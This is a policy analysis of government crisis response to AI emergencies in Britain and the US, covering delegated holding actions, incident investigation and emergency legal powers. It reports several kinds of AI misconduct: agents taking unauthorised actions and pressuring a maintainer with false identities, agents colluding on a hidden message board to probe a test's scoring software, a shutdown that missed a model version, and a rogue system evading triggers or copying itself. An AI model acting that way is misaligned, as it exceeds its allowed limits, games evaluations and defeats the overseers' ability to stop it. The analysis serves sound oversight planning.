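Governments usually deal with slow meetings by making some of the decisions before the emergency. Ministers agree on a trigger, choose an official who can act when it occurs, and list the actions that official may take while leaders are still gathering. This removes most of the time spent convening and deciding.

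Suppose that detection takes four hours, notification one, convening three, decision one and execution one, for a total of ten hours. If the number of compromised systems doubles every two hours, it grows 32-fold in that time. If a duty official can act within minutes of being notified, the total falls to about six hours and the growth to eightfold. These numbers are also illustrative, but they show why it can be worth delegating a decision even when ministers could meet the same afternoon.

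The Amber Book already allows for pre-agreed triggers, but they lead to advice that COBR should meet. To save time, a trigger has to lead directly to action. A possible starting point for such a trigger is American guidance of 16 October 2026 on "control incidents", described in Eurasia Review's *The Next AI Incident May Have No Hacker*. The standards body NIST, the National Security Agency and the cyber agency CISA use the term for significant actions that highly capable AI agents take without being told to, and that breach the limits on their task or on human oversight. The guidance is voluntary and mainly concerns training and testing.

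On its own, that definition would probably trigger action too often. In AISI's tests in July 2026, agents took unauthorised actions in the real world in 10 of 122 runs, or about 8 per cent. One agent tried to get malicious code into a public software project and used false identities to press the maintainer to accept it. The maintainer refused, and investigators found no resulting harm. AISI had allowed internet access and switched off some safeguards, so the rate is a poor guide to how ordinary products behave. But a government that intervened after every such run would have done so up to ten times in one set of tests. A better trigger would add a condition that somebody can check quickly, such as the operator being unable to stop the agent within 30 minutes.

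The Crisis Senior Responsible Owner can make interim decisions, but the role may still be unfilled in the first few hours of an emergency. A plan could give a duty official limited authority for that period and state which actions the official may take, how long they last and which minister to tell. It would also have to name someone at the company who can carry out the official's instructions at 3 am. Many companies would probably cooperate, but the official would need a legal basis for any order that a company resisted.

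The best actions to delegate are reversible holding actions, which stop a situation from getting worse while leaving the main choice open. They include suspending a cloud account, disconnecting a test environment from the internet, isolating part of a network and preserving logs. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* (2026) recommends preparing some larger measures nationally, including the authority to order emergency shutdowns across sectors and the technical means to divide networks so that trouble in one part can't spread. It also says that containment may delay a permanent loss of control without stopping the AI system from trying to gain control. A holding action therefore does little good unless leaders use the extra time.

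The DWP's precautionary shutdown in November 2026 was a holding action of this kind. TVN24's *Premier* reported that Andy Burnham defended it to MPs as a rehearsed step to protect people's data.

### The case against acting early

Officials who act early have worse information. At about 10:30 on 11 September, the White House heard that another hijacked aircraft was 5 to 10 miles away. Cheney again authorised fighters to engage it, but it turned out to be a medical helicopter. The slow chain of command that had failed to stop United 93 may have helped protect the helicopter's crew. An official with authority to act on AI alarms would also sometimes act on a false one.

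The official should be allowed to take only holding actions that would do little harm if the alarm were false. Suppose that one alarm in ten is real and the official responds to all of them. This is worthwhile if acting early in the real case prevents more than ten times the harm that a single holding action causes. Disconnecting a test environment for six hours would often meet this condition, since the main harm is a delayed experiment. Shutting down a model that hospitals rely on might not, so it should require stronger evidence or a minister's approval.

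The arithmetic doesn't include the effect of repeated false alarms on staff. People who have disconnected a system nine times unnecessarily may hesitate the tenth time, or raise the threshold without telling anyone. Officials would need to count the false alarms and change the trigger openly if there were too many.

A second difficulty is accountability. Ministers answer to Parliament and the public can vote them out, while most people will never learn a duty official's name. If the official shuts down a service that millions use, ministers may claim credit if the shutdown works and blame the official if it doesn't. Delegation can also become permanent if nobody reviews what an earlier minister approved.

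But ministers would still make the important choice, and with more time to think. They would approve the trigger and the permitted actions beforehand, and any action could lapse after a few hours unless a minister renewed it. The realistic alternative in a fast emergency is often improvisation, which can be even less accountable than a written delegation, since the delegation would at least record who could do what. On 11 September the Secret Service asked for fighters from Andrews Air Force Base outside the military chain of command. Those pilots flew with permission to decide for themselves when to shoot, and neither Cheney nor President George W. Bush knew they had taken off.

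Shutdowns can also disrupt more than planners expect. During the DWP's shutdown, people couldn't claim a new benefit online, report a relative's death or check their pension account, TVN24 reported, and the department moved 600 extra staff to its telephone helpline. Martin reported on 1 December that the services were still down, with no date for their return. The shutdown was reversible in principle, but the department had to make sure the systems were safe before switching them back on.

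Departments can reduce the harm from a shutdown by planning for the outage that follows as well as the shutdown itself. The DWP said it would not penalise people who missed appointments or couldn't update their details because of the attack, according to IBTimes UK. Planners can also start with narrower actions, such as blocking one account or stopping new copies of a model from starting, before turning off a whole service. But a department that doesn't know where an intruder is may have to disconnect everything.

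The risk of escalation with another state is the strongest reason to limit what officials can do alone. If a copied model were running on servers in China, disabling them remotely could look like an American or British cyberattack. The official might also be wrong about who was responsible. One of the fighter pilots over Washington on 11 September had not been told why he was there, and when he saw the Pentagon burning, he thought of a Russian missile fired from the sea.

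Automatic responses abroad are not safe enough. Officials using delegated powers should act only on systems at home, and do no more abroad than warn their counterparts and ask for help. Heads of government or senior ministers should decide on anything that interferes with a computer in another country without permission. Some copies of the AI in other countries would survive longer as a result, but that seems better than starting a conflict because of a duty officer's guess.

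Pre-agreed triggers have one weakness peculiar to AI. *AI Loss of Control Incident Management* warns that a rogue system may anticipate containment measures and prepare for them. A system that knew of a trigger might stay just below it, or copy itself before anyone disconnected the original. Governments can keep the exact thresholds secret and let officials act on suspicious behaviour that falls short of them, but this restores some of the discretion that triggers were meant to limit.

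### Which emergencies can wait for a meeting

When choosing which decisions to delegate, the government has to consider both speed and whether anyone can take a reversible action at home that causes little disruption. Most AI emergencies involve some decisions that should come before any meeting and others that can wait for one.

| Emergency | Action before any meeting | Decisions that can wait for a meeting |
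|---|---|---|
| Attack spreading across networks | Isolate affected systems; suspend the attackers' accounts | Longer shutdowns of public services; any response to a foreign state |
| Escaped model with copies running | Cut off its accounts and known servers at home | Action against servers abroad; wider shutdowns |
| Theft of weights in progress | Cut the connection; preserve logs | Diplomacy, sanctions and help for the company |
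| Theft discovered weeks later | Preserve evidence; close the weakness | Almost everything else, on a daily cycle |
| Users bypassing safeguards to get help with a biological weapon | Suspend the accounts; restrict the model's answers | Public health measures; withdrawing the model altogether |
| Worrying results in a company's internal tests | Pause the test | Whether the company may continue, over days |

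COBR's seven-hour cycle would suit the last three cases reasonably well if the government learns of them in time. In the biological case, the holding action works only if a company still controls access to the model. If anyone can download the weights, there is no account to suspend, and ministers would have to concentrate on finding the people involved and preparing hospitals.

In the first three cases, a meeting can set the direction of the response, but engineers and duty officials have to carry out the first containment. The same applies whenever nobody yet knows how fast the problem is growing. To estimate a doubling time, investigators need at least two counts taken some hours apart. If they find 40 compromised systems at noon and 160 at 4 pm, the number appears to be doubling every two hours. But the second count may be higher only because more people are looking. Containment should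 already be in place while investigators check whether the growth is real.

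## Finding out what the AI system is doing

Officials can disconnect a server without knowing much about the AI system running on it. To decide what to do next, ministers or department heads need to know which model is involved, who is running it, whether it is still acting, where any copies are, and what stopping it would break. Most of the evidence on these points is outside government.

| Question | Who is likely to hold the evidence | Main difficulty |
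|---|---|---|
| Which model is it? | The developer, in its activity logs; the victim, in traces on its network | Somebody has to compare the two sets of records |
| Who is running it? | The developer or cloud provider, in customer accounts; intelligence agencies, if a foreign state is involved | Stolen accounts and false names |
| Is it still acting? | The developer, cloud providers and victims, through live monitoring | A quiet system may have stopped or may only be waiting |
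| Where are the copies? | Cloud providers and the developer, in network records; intelligence agencies, for servers abroad | Nobody can prove that the list is complete |
| What would stopping it break? | The organisations that use it, and the departments responsible for them | The developer may not know what its customers have built on the model |

Testing contractors may hold some of the evidence too. TechRadar's *UK cyber defenses ‘likely’ to be breached, warns AI minister* (2026) reports that the Israeli firm Irregular was evaluating the agents in several of the 2026 incidents. An official who called only the developer might have missed part of the record. If anyone can download the model's weights, the developer may have no record, and investigators have to work from the victim's network and whatever hosting companies can tell them.

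Whether the system is still acting is the most urgent question, because the answer determines how long everything else can wait. The last question is probably the most neglected. A developer knows which companies pay for its model, but if one of them uses it in a scheduling tool sold to hospitals, the developer may not know which hospitals have the tool. The health department would have to ask the hospitals, and it can't start until somebody has identified the model.

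The attack on the DWP shows how little a government may know after several days. Andy Burnham attributed it to AI tools four days after staff noticed it. At that point the authorities had not yet determined who was responsible, according to WSOC-TV's *UK's Burnham warns the world is at an AI tipping point* (2026), and nobody had publicly named a model. Burnham ordered an urgent investigation into the cause, according to 10 Downing Street's *We need to draw a line in the sand*. He cited the speed of the attack, but speed alone is weak evidence of AI use because hackers have used fast automated software for decades.

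### Britain's scientific advisers

The Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE) is the formal source of scientific advice in a British crisis, and the Government Chief Scientific Adviser usually chairs it. The Cabinet Office decides whether to activate it, after consulting the Government Office for Science and the lead department. Under the UK government's Amber Book, SAGE typically meets before COBR, and the Chief Scientific Adviser then represents SAGE at the ministers' meeting. SAGE does not make policy or operational decisions.

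The Chief Scientific Adviser can also call a precautionary SAGE about a growing risk that has not yet required COBR. This happened in 2024, when bird flu was spreading among livestock in the United States. Experts from inside and outside government discussed the main scientific uncertainties and the thresholds for further action. The same procedure would suit a worrying test result at an AI company, since the specialists could disagree about what it meant before ministers had to act.

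The Joint Intelligence Organisation in the Cabinet Office coordinates intelligence separately from SAGE. This division causes little trouble in most floods or epidemics, but in an AI emergency both bodies might be trying to explain the same logs. SAGE could advise that a model's behaviour looked like a malfunction while the intelligence analysts thought a hostile state was directing it. The COBR secretariat could put both views in its information picture, but ministers would still need somebody to explain why they differed. The two groups would do well to compare their evidence before the meeting, even if that took an hour.

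A committee of scientists also depends on other people to collect the evidence. The Amber Book acknowledges that timely and accurate information is hard to get early in a crisis, when the pace strains departments' normal arrangements for scientific advice. In an AI emergency, many of the people best able to interpret that information would work for AI companies or have recently left them. SAGE could still consult them, but the chair would need to know which of them had an interest in the answer.

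### AISI and the National Cyber Security Centre

The AI Security Institute (AISI) probably knows more about how advanced models behave than any other part of the British government. In June 2026 it listed its main work as testing models before release, informing policymakers and researching solutions, but did not list emergency response.

The AI Security Institute's place in government is also unsettled. Its page on the government website describes it as part of the Cabinet Office, while its own website still places it in the technology department. A move to the Cabinet Office would bring it closer to the COBR secretariat. It has had a direct route to the Prime Minister since August 2025, when its chief technology officer, Jade Leung, also became Keir Starmer's AI adviser (UK government, *Appointment of Jade Leung as the Prime Minister's AI adviser*, 2025). AISI still listed her in both jobs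 in June 2026, shortly before Burnham took office. Having one person in both jobs helps get a warning through quickly, but in an emergency the institute and the Prime Minister's office would both want that person's time.

As Cavanaugh and Camilleri (2026) point out in *Britain's AI Assurance Approach Needs a Second Act*, AISI has no legal power to make a company share a model and relies on developers' goodwill. Its access also depends on the US government. In September 2026, news reports said the White House had asked OpenAI and Anthropic to withhold new models from British testers until the US had reviewed them. According to The Indian Express article *UK given access to safety-test latest AI models, minister says*, AISI wrote that month that Anthropic was limiting its Mythos 5.1 model to organisations in the US.

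The interruption was only partial. A Cabinet Office spokesperson said in September that AISI had just tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra before its public release, according to LBC's *PM acknowledges AI ‘risks’*. On 12 October Kanishka Narayan, the AI minister, announced that AISI was testing the latest generation of models, including Google's Gemini 4 Argon. He was confident this would continue but said a country relying on someone else's technology had to be "clear-eyed about the permanence of any outcome".

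Earlier testing would save time in an emergency. If AISI already knows how a model behaves, its staff can say whether a new transcript is unusual and which tasks the model could plausibly manage. Otherwise, they have to work this out during the crisis. Even if AISI has access to the model and can test what it is able to do, it still needs the logs to find out what the system has done. The public descriptions of the voluntary agreements cover testing before release but do not mention logs from a live incident.

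The National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), part of the intelligence agency GCHQ, helps victim organisations find out how an intruder got in and whether it is still there. In the Hugging Face case, the victim and the developer identified the attackers by comparing what each company had seen. The NCSC and AISI could do the same for the British government, provided the developer shared its records.

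After the summer's incidents, Ollie Whitehouse, the NCSC's chief technology officer, said that developers and users needed clear response plans and that detecting an incident afterwards would not be enough (NCSC, 2026). In his speech on 12 October, Narayan said that AISI, the NCSC and the culture department, which now has a cyber minister, would work together to "develop robust ways" to respond to incidents involving AI agents (Infosecurity Magazine, *UK Government Announces Sweeping New AI Security Plans*). The work would focus on how to contain incidents and support the people affected (Professional Security, *Minister on AI, comment*, 2026). That brief description does not mention working out what the system is and where it is running, which comes between detection and containment.

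Seven weeks later, there was no public sign of a procedure, a duty team or an agreement with developers. The three bodies may have produced something and kept it secret so that attackers could not read it. The National Cyber Action Plan, due on 9 December, would be an obvious place to announce any results.

Nuala Polo of the Ada Lovelace Institute, a research organisation, criticised the October announcement for including no new regulatory power, no timetable and no obligation on AI developers. She also noted, in ITPro's *UK's AI minister promises greater safeguards*, that any duty to report incidents might apply only to the operators of essential services. That would be a serious gap for an investigation, because a hospital could report what happened on its own network but would have no way of knowing whether the same agents were attacking somebody else.

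### CAISI and the American agencies

The US has much more technical expertise in government than Britain, but spreads it across more organisations. CAISI, which the Trump administration renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence in 2026, examines unreleased models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Microsoft and xAI, according to Financial Express' *Who is Arvind Raman?* (2026). Its access, like AISI's, grew out of the companies' voluntary commitments.

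CAISI is small for the job. Its budget is $10 million a year, about an eighth of AISI's, and it has lost staff and stopped publishing its research, according to ABC News' *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026). Collin Burns left as director within days of his appointment in April, after the White House realised that he had worked for Anthropic, according to a Washington Post report cited in MeriTalk's *CAISI Director Chris Fall Stepping Down*. His successor, Chris Fall, resigned three months later. Arvind Raman, who runs CAISI's parent body, has been acting director since.

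In October the administration was planning to move three senior CAISI officials to the White House. They would report to Michael Kratsios, the technology adviser, and Sean Cairncross, the National Cyber Director, according to CNA's *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*. A White House official attributed the plan to coordination problems with the Commerce Department. Supporters think being closer to the President could bring CAISI more influence and money, but critics worry that political staff could tone down its findings to suit the AI industry.

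In an emergency, the shorter route to the White House is an advantage because department heads could hear a technical assessment directly from the people who understand it. But three senior people are a large loss for a centre that size, which still has to run the tests. The independence problem could also delay warnings, since a tester who expects trouble for delivering bad news may wait for more evidence. It would be better to give CAISI a direct line to the NSC's crisis staff and leave its scientists where they are.

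Other agencies would have to answer most of the questions that CAISI can't:

- CISA can examine a victim's network, with the victim's agreement, and warn others what to look for.
- The FBI can investigate who opened an account or rented a server, and can seek a court's permission to obtain records.
- The National Security Agency and the CIA can look for foreign involvement and for copies running abroad.
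- The energy department's national laboratories have scientists who could judge whether a model's instructions for a nuclear, chemical or biological weapon would work.

If the emergency counts as a significant cyber incident, a Cyber Unified Coordination Group can combine the findings of the testers, the FBI's cyber investigators and the laboratories' weapons scientists. Otherwise, the job would probably fall to Jay Clayton, who coordinates AI policy and the intelligence agencies. He has the authority to ask for a joint assessment, but the three groups work for different departments.

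CISA and the FBI take reports of cyberattacks at all hours. Neither ABC News nor CNA mentions a comparable duty team at CAISI, and AISI's list of its work doesn't include one either. Such a team would be expensive for CAISI. At an assumed $250,000 per person, its whole budget would pay for 40 people, with nothing left for computers, and staffing just five desks around the clock would take 21 of them. An on-call rota of a few specialists would be more realistic, and CISA's duty officers and the White House Situation Room would both have its telephone number.

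### How long the Hugging Face investigation took

METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, published its account of the Hugging Face attack on 26 August, 44 days after the attack ended. *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration...* (2026) reported that about 1,200 supposedly isolated agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 of them had joined the attack, and they seemed to be trying mainly to learn how the test's scoring software worked rather than to steal the answers.

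METR's findings cover the agents' reasoning as well as their actions. Only OpenAI could have supplied the records of that reasoning, so the investigation depended on the company's cooperation. A government team relying on the victim's evidence could have described the break-in, but would have found it very hard to count the agents or explain why they broke in.

The 44 days overstate how long the investigation took. METR could hardly have started before 20 July, when OpenAI realised that its own agents were probably responsible. That gave METR at most 37 days, including time spent writing. OpenAI also had some answers much earlier. The table counts from the alert on 19 July that led OpenAI's staff to stop the tests.

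| What investigators had established | Time since the alert |
|---|---|
| Something was wrong, and the tests had to stop | 5½ hours |
| OpenAI's own agents were probably behind the attack | About 1 day |
| Work on the main family of models had stopped, or so OpenAI believed | 4 days |
| The shutdown had missed one version | 10 days |
| How many agents had taken part, and what they seemed to want | 38 days |

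A crisis committee could have used the first two answers to stop looking for a hostile state and to ask OpenAI to shut down the test, without knowing about the 70,000 messages. The full account matters more for preventing the next attack, because it explains how agents that were meant to work alone cooperated.

The fourth row is more worrying for ministers. For six days, the developer's own staff, with full access to its systems, gave the best available answer to "is it still running?", and it was wrong. A government receiving the same assurance might have stood down its response. Investigators should therefore say how confident they are in an early answer and when they will check again. The checking should be done by people who did not carry out the shutdown, because those who did are likely to look in the same places twice.

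Motive falls between the two kinds of answer. If a committee had known on 20 July that the agents were trying to understand the scoring software, it could have been more confident that ending the test would end the attacks. But investigators infer a model's motive partly from the reasoning it writes down. That reasoning may not reflect what drove its behaviour, so a committee should not rely heavily on such an inference on the second day.

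The quick assessment and the full account also need different people. In the first days, the engineers who understand the system best are busy containing it, and long interviews with investigators would slow them down. One or two of them could give the government an oral update every few hours while another team preserves the records for the full account. Participants in crisis exercises have asked for this kind of rapid analysis. Neither AISI nor CAISI has publicly set a deadline for providing it.

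After the attack, a House of Commons committee asked the government, in a letter published by UK Parliament, how it had assessed the incident's implications and how confident it was that developers tested their models robustly before release. The government could answer the first question from published reports, but to answer the second it would need to see tests that companies run on models they may never release.

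### AISI's letter to the Prime Minister

On 29 November 2026, AISI's directors wrote to warn the Prime Minister about recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems without human involvement. Burnham published their letter the next day (de Zoete and Burnikell (2026), in *Letter to Prime Minister Andy Burnham from AI Security Institute*). There was no incident to respond to, so the letter is a useful example of technical advice given before a crisis.

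The directors wrote that they "believe, though remain highly uncertain" that AI capabilities could advance faster than people's ability to oversee and control them. They added that current safety techniques have "significant limitations" and that no reliable evidence shows those techniques will be adequate for substantially more capable systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action*.

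Inc. Russia (2026), a business publication, reported that Anthropic's Claude models did most of the work in 26 per cent of the company's research tasks in August, under human supervision, up from less than 1 per cent in February. It also reported that the average researcher at OpenAI now directs agents doing the equivalent of almost six eight-hour days of work every day, up from about half a day's work at the start of the year. The directors thought this could speed up AI development considerably as early as 2027. Even partial automation worried them, because people may be unable to check all the code and experiments that AI systems produce. Companies would then have to use other AI systems to do the checking, and mistakes could carry over into the next generation of models.

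They acknowledged that much of the data came from the developers' own estimates, and that Anthropic had not recorded any fully autonomous development of a new model. They also accepted that progress could be slowed by shortages of computing power and training data, or by AI systems' inability to interpret ambiguous results. AISI's own tests provide firmer evidence that AI is getting better at hacking, though this does not necessarily mean it is getting better at building AI. The length of the cyber tasks that AI could complete alone had been doubling every eight months, and by February the doubling time had fallen to under five months, according to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*.

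A minister could reasonably find the letter frustrating. According to published accounts, it gives no probability, no date by which control might fail and no event that should trigger a response. It would not justify closing a laboratory. But it also describes a problem with waiting for better evidence: signs of self-improvement may become available only after the process has begun, according to Politico's account in UA.News' *British PM to create AI committee*. Companies increasingly use their best models internally for months before release, so the government could learn of those signs even later.

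Burnham's response was mainly diplomatic. He will chair the new Cabinet committee on AI, and he promised to seek an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. He had spoken to the heads of Anthropic and Google DeepMind on 28 November, the day before the letter's date, and planned to call the head of OpenAI. AISI is drafting voluntary standards on monitoring advanced models, managing their risks and being open about automated research. These steps are sensible, but most would take months to have an effect.

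The crisis system offers two quicker steps. The Chief Scientific Adviser could convene a precautionary SAGE meeting on the letter, as happened for bird flu in 2024, and ask it what evidence would justify moving from preparation to an emergency response. Ministers could also ask each developer which unreleased models it uses internally and whom to call at night if one of them goes wrong. The government could take both steps without accepting the directors' forecast, and the second would help in almost any AI emergency.

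The committee could then choose a few measurements for AISI to report regularly, and set levels at which it must inform the Cabinet Office. The share of research led by AI is one candidate. It rose at least 26-fold in the six months to August, doubling on average at least once every five and a half weeks. A yearly report could have missed almost the whole rise, while monthly reports would have given ministers several chances to ask about it. AISI would have to check how each company calculates its figure, because a company could stay below the reporting level by changing what it counts as research.

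## What the government can order once it has decided

Once COBR or the NSC has agreed that an AI system must stop running, a minister in Britain, or the President or an agency in the United States, has to order a company to stop it. All of them need a law that allows the order, as does any official who was given the authority in advance.

### From the meeting to the data centre

Suppose a meeting ends with a decision to suspend a named model at a named data centre. Someone with the necessary legal power signs the order and sends it to a company that can carry it out. Several companies may be able to act, and each can switch off something different.

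| Recipient | What it can switch off | What else may stop |
|---|---|---|
| Developer | The model, wherever the developer runs it | Products that customers have built on the model |
| Cloud provider | The account or the servers running the model | Other work on the same account or servers |
| Data centre operator | Power or network connections to part or all of the building | Other tenants' systems |
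| Electricity company | The mains supply | Possibly nothing at first, because of backup generators |

The developer can usually stop a model most precisely, but it may have no access to an escaped copy on servers that somebody else has rented. The government needs the cloud provider to stop that copy. A company that owns only the data centre building often can't see what its tenants are running, so it would have to cut off equipment without knowing what else was on it.

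It would be better for the order to name the model and the account, and to require the provider to keep both from restarting on any equipment it controls. Engineers build large cloud services to move work elsewhere when a site fails, so an order that covered only one building could send the model to another. Somebody independent then has to check that the shutdown is complete, because OpenAI's first shutdown in July 2026 was not.

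Even a company that is willing to cooperate may want a formal order. A cloud provider that cuts off a customer could be sued for breach of contract, and a formal order gives it a defence. The US Defense Production Act, for example, protects companies from liability for complying with orders made under it.

### Emergency regulations in Britain

The broadest British power is in Part 2 of the Civil Contingencies Act 2004. It lets the government make temporary laws, called emergency regulations, before Parliament votes on them. These can do almost anything an Act of Parliament can, including taking or destroying property and creating criminal offences.

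Part 2 defines an emergency as an event that threatens serious damage to human welfare or the environment in the UK, or as war or terrorism that threatens serious damage to the country's security. Damage to human welfare counts only if the event causes or may cause a listed harm, such as death, injury, damage to property, or disruption to health services, transport, communications or supplies of money, food, water and energy. An AI-enabled attack on hospitals would clearly qualify. A foreign spy agency's theft of an AI model would be harder to fit within this definition, because espionage is neither war nor terrorism. Ministers would have to argue that the stolen model might cause one of the listed harms to human welfare.

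Whoever makes the regulations must also be satisfied on several points.

| Test | Applied to an order to suspend a model |
|---|---|
| An emergency "has occurred, is occurring or is about to occur" | Easy during an attack on hospitals; arguable for an escaped copy that has done nothing yet |
| The regulations are necessary to prevent, control or mitigate it | Harder if the company has agreed to stop, or if an existing law would work in time |
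| The need is urgent | Easy if the model is still running; harder if the government has known about the danger for months |
| The regulations are appropriate and proportionate | Easier for one account than for a whole data centre |

The King normally makes the regulations, on ministers' advice, through an Order in Council. If arranging one would cause serious delay, the Prime Minister, a secretary of state or a Treasury commissioner can make them alone. If the text had been drafted in advance, a minister could probably sign it within hours of a COBR meeting.

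Parliament votes on the regulations after they are made. The government must put them before Parliament as soon as reasonably practicable, and they lapse seven days later unless both Houses approve them. Parliament can also amend or cancel them. They last for 30 days at most, although ministers can make new ones if the legal tests are still met. Courts can strike them down for breaching human rights law.

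No government has used Part 2. During the COVID-19 pandemic, ministers relied on public health law and then on the Coronavirus Act 2020, partly because they had enough warning to pass new legislation. If a loss of control built up slowly and AISI had been warning of the danger for months, a company's lawyers could use the same reasoning against the government and ask why it had not already legislated.

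Emergency regulations could apply to a cloud provider with a data centre in Britain, even if its parent company is American. This matters because Amazon and Microsoft hold 70 to 80 per cent of the public cloud market, according to Chi Onwurah, who chairs the Commons science and technology committee. She gave MPs these figures in a debate on 16 June, recorded in Hansard's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026).

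Ministers would have less power over a developer with no staff or equipment in Britain. The emergency can begin abroad, and ministers could order British networks to block the developer's service, but they would struggle to make a company in California switch off servers in Texas. Offences under the regulations carry no more than three months in prison, and the police could not arrest anyone in another country without that country's help.

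Ministers might find narrower laws quicker to use. Under the Investigatory Powers Act 2016, a secretary of state can issue a notice ordering a telecommunications operator to take specified steps for national security, if a judicial commissioner approves. The notice can be used to deal with a civil emergency, and the definition of an operator is probably wide enough to include many cloud services. The Communications Act 2003 also lets a secretary of state require the regulator, Ofcom, to suspend or restrict a network provider on grounds of national security or public safety. Parliament wrote neither law with AI models in mind. Operators must keep national security notices secret, so the public cannot tell whether ministers have used one to control an AI model.

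### The argument over a last-resort power

In 2026 some MPs and peers tried to give ministers a power designed for AI emergencies by amending the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, which updates the security rules for essential services and extends them to data centres. Alex Sobel, a Labour MP, proposed an amendment in the Commons with support from the campaign group ControlAI. Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer, proposed another version in the Lords in September.

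Sobel's text gives the fuller picture of how such a power might work. Under Sobel's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* (2026), a secretary of state could direct the shutdown of a data centre, or of an AI system in one, during an "AI security or operational emergency". The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that:

- something had compromised an important network or information system;
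- an AI system had caused or contributed to the compromise;
- the compromise posed a catastrophic risk, such as large-scale disruption to essential services or severe harm to human life.

The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days and try to arrange a debate in each House. Companies could ask the High Court to cancel enforcement measures or award compensation. Data centre operators would have to install the equipment needed for a shutdown, keep a secure line open to the minister and hold regular exercises.

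Clement-Jones said the government lacked a clear statutory power to direct an emergency shutdown. According to TechRadar's *Lords call for a 'kill switch' on powerful AI systems*, he called his amendment a "vital safety net" for use only as a last resort. He was not generally keen on giving ministers more discretion, and in UK Parliament's *Third Marshalled List of Amendments to be moved in Grand Committee* (2026), he proposes removing a power for ministers to change the bill's rules on consultation and scrutiny.

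The government rejected the call for an AI "kill switch" on 11 September. A spokesperson said that Britain "cannot simply turn AI off" and that blocking models in the UK would not stop people developing or misusing them elsewhere. LBC's *UK Government rejects call for ‘kill switch’* (2026) also quotes the spokesperson as saying that companies were responsible for developing their products safely. Officials said the government was considering more targeted measures, which would have to be proportionate.

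This reply partly misses the proposal, which concerned particular systems in British data centres and did not depend on stopping AI everywhere. Shutting down one of ten copies of a system can still be worthwhile if that copy is attacking a hospital. But the government is right that such a power has limits. If the attackers who hit the DWP in November ran their AI tools on servers abroad, a British shutdown power would not have stopped those tools. Kelly (2026), in *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, reports a similar view from industry, that Britain would also have to reduce its reliance on foreign technology.

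Supporters also said Sobel's clause would do more than its wording allows. Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, said it would help if somebody were developing superintelligent AI in Britain, according to Computer Weekly's *MPs propose ‘kill switch’ to shut down rogue AI systems*. But the clause covers only AI systems made available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to essential services, and only after a compromise. It would probably not cover a dangerous model still being tested, such as the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack, or an escaped copy that had not yet broken into anything.

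A shutdown mechanism could become a target. In the June debate, MPs worried that hostile states could use kill switches hidden in imported devices, and one cited hundreds of Chinese-made buses in Norway and Denmark. Remote shutdown equipment in every British data centre would appeal to the same states. Operators could reduce that risk by having their own staff carry out the order after checking it over the secure line, but this would take longer. Shutting down a whole data centre could also disconnect hospitals and banks that had nothing to do with the AI system.

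Even so, there is a good case for the preparation that Sobel wanted. The Civil Contingencies Act gives ministers very wide authority, but it doesn't require data centres to practise turning off a single customer or to keep a minister's telephone number. Parliament could require both without requiring a remote switch. A statutory power available before any compromise, limited to a few days and to particular accounts or servers, would then fill the clearest gap in existing law.

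The government chose to seek information first. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* reports that the government tabled an amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI security incidents happen. Detailed rules and consultation with industry would follow. Miller writes in *Cyber security* that the clause lets the government gather information when an incident results from a "loss of oversight or control" of an AI agent. When asked in the Commons for an example, the minister said he might have to provide one in writing.

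Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, reads the clause more broadly. She argues that it would let ministers inspect AI companies, require tests and penalise firms that refuse. A foreign developer could be covered as a "critical supplier" if a British energy company or data centre used its model. She objects that regulation already delays access to models that Britain needs for cyber defence. She cites research by the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that developers had delayed or withheld 7 per cent of model releases in the UK compared with the US.

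That is a drawback, but an inspection power could help in an emergency, when officials need to see logs as well as shut a system down. Whether it could force a developer in California to hand over its logs would depend on what business the company did in Britain.

The bill had not become law by the start of December 2026, when ITPro still called it upcoming. MPs had debated it again in late November, after changes in the Lords, and coverage of that debate describes the information clause but no shutdown power. Ministers may return to the subject, because they were exploring powers to restrict access to AI systems that pose serious national security risks (Howse, 2026, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill*). A separate part of the bill would let a secretary of state direct regulated companies for national security. That part might support an order to a data centre, although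 a court could expect clearer wording to justify closing one down.

According to Mondaq's *Digital Explainer*, the technology department, which introduced the bill, no longer exists, and the culture department now sponsors it. Any secretary of state can usually sign an order that the law assigns to "the Secretary of State", so the change need not delay a shutdown, but it does make it less clear which department would lead the response.

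### American emergency laws

A President needs legal authority to close a data centre, and advice from the NSC does not provide it. In April 1952 Harry Truman seized the country's steel mills to prevent a strike during the Korean War. The Supreme Court ruled in June that neither Congress nor the Constitution had given him the authority to do so. The government's lawyers would therefore look for a statute, most likely one of three.

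| Law | Main condition | Fit with an order to suspend a model |
|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act (1977) | An "unusual and extraordinary threat" from wholly or substantially outside the US, and a declared national emergency | Good if foreigners are renting the servers; poor if an American company's model malfunctions at home |
| Defense Production Act (1950) | The President considers the action "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense" | Indirect; he could give the computing capacity to somebody else |
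| Section 706 of the Communications Act (1934) | For wired networks, "a state or threat of war involving the United States" | Poor unless a hostile state is behind the emergency |

The International Emergency Economic Powers Act is the basis for most American sanctions. It lets the President block dealings in property in which a foreign country or foreign national has an interest. Barack Obama declared a national emergency over foreign cyberattacks in 2015, and later presidents renewed it. If a foreign group were running a stolen model on rented American servers, the Treasury could sanction the group, and the cloud provider would have to stop serving it.

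The act is much harder to apply to an American developer's escaped model. The government could point to the developer's foreign investors or to copies on servers abroad, but it would have to show that a substantial part of the threat came from outside the country. Congress also exempted "information or informational materials" from the President's power over imports and exports, and in 2020 federal judges relied partly on that exemption to block restrictions on TikTok. No court has decided whether the exemption covers a model's weights. In February 2026 the Supreme Court held that the act does not authorise tariffs, which suggests that judges may resist other broad readings of its general wording.

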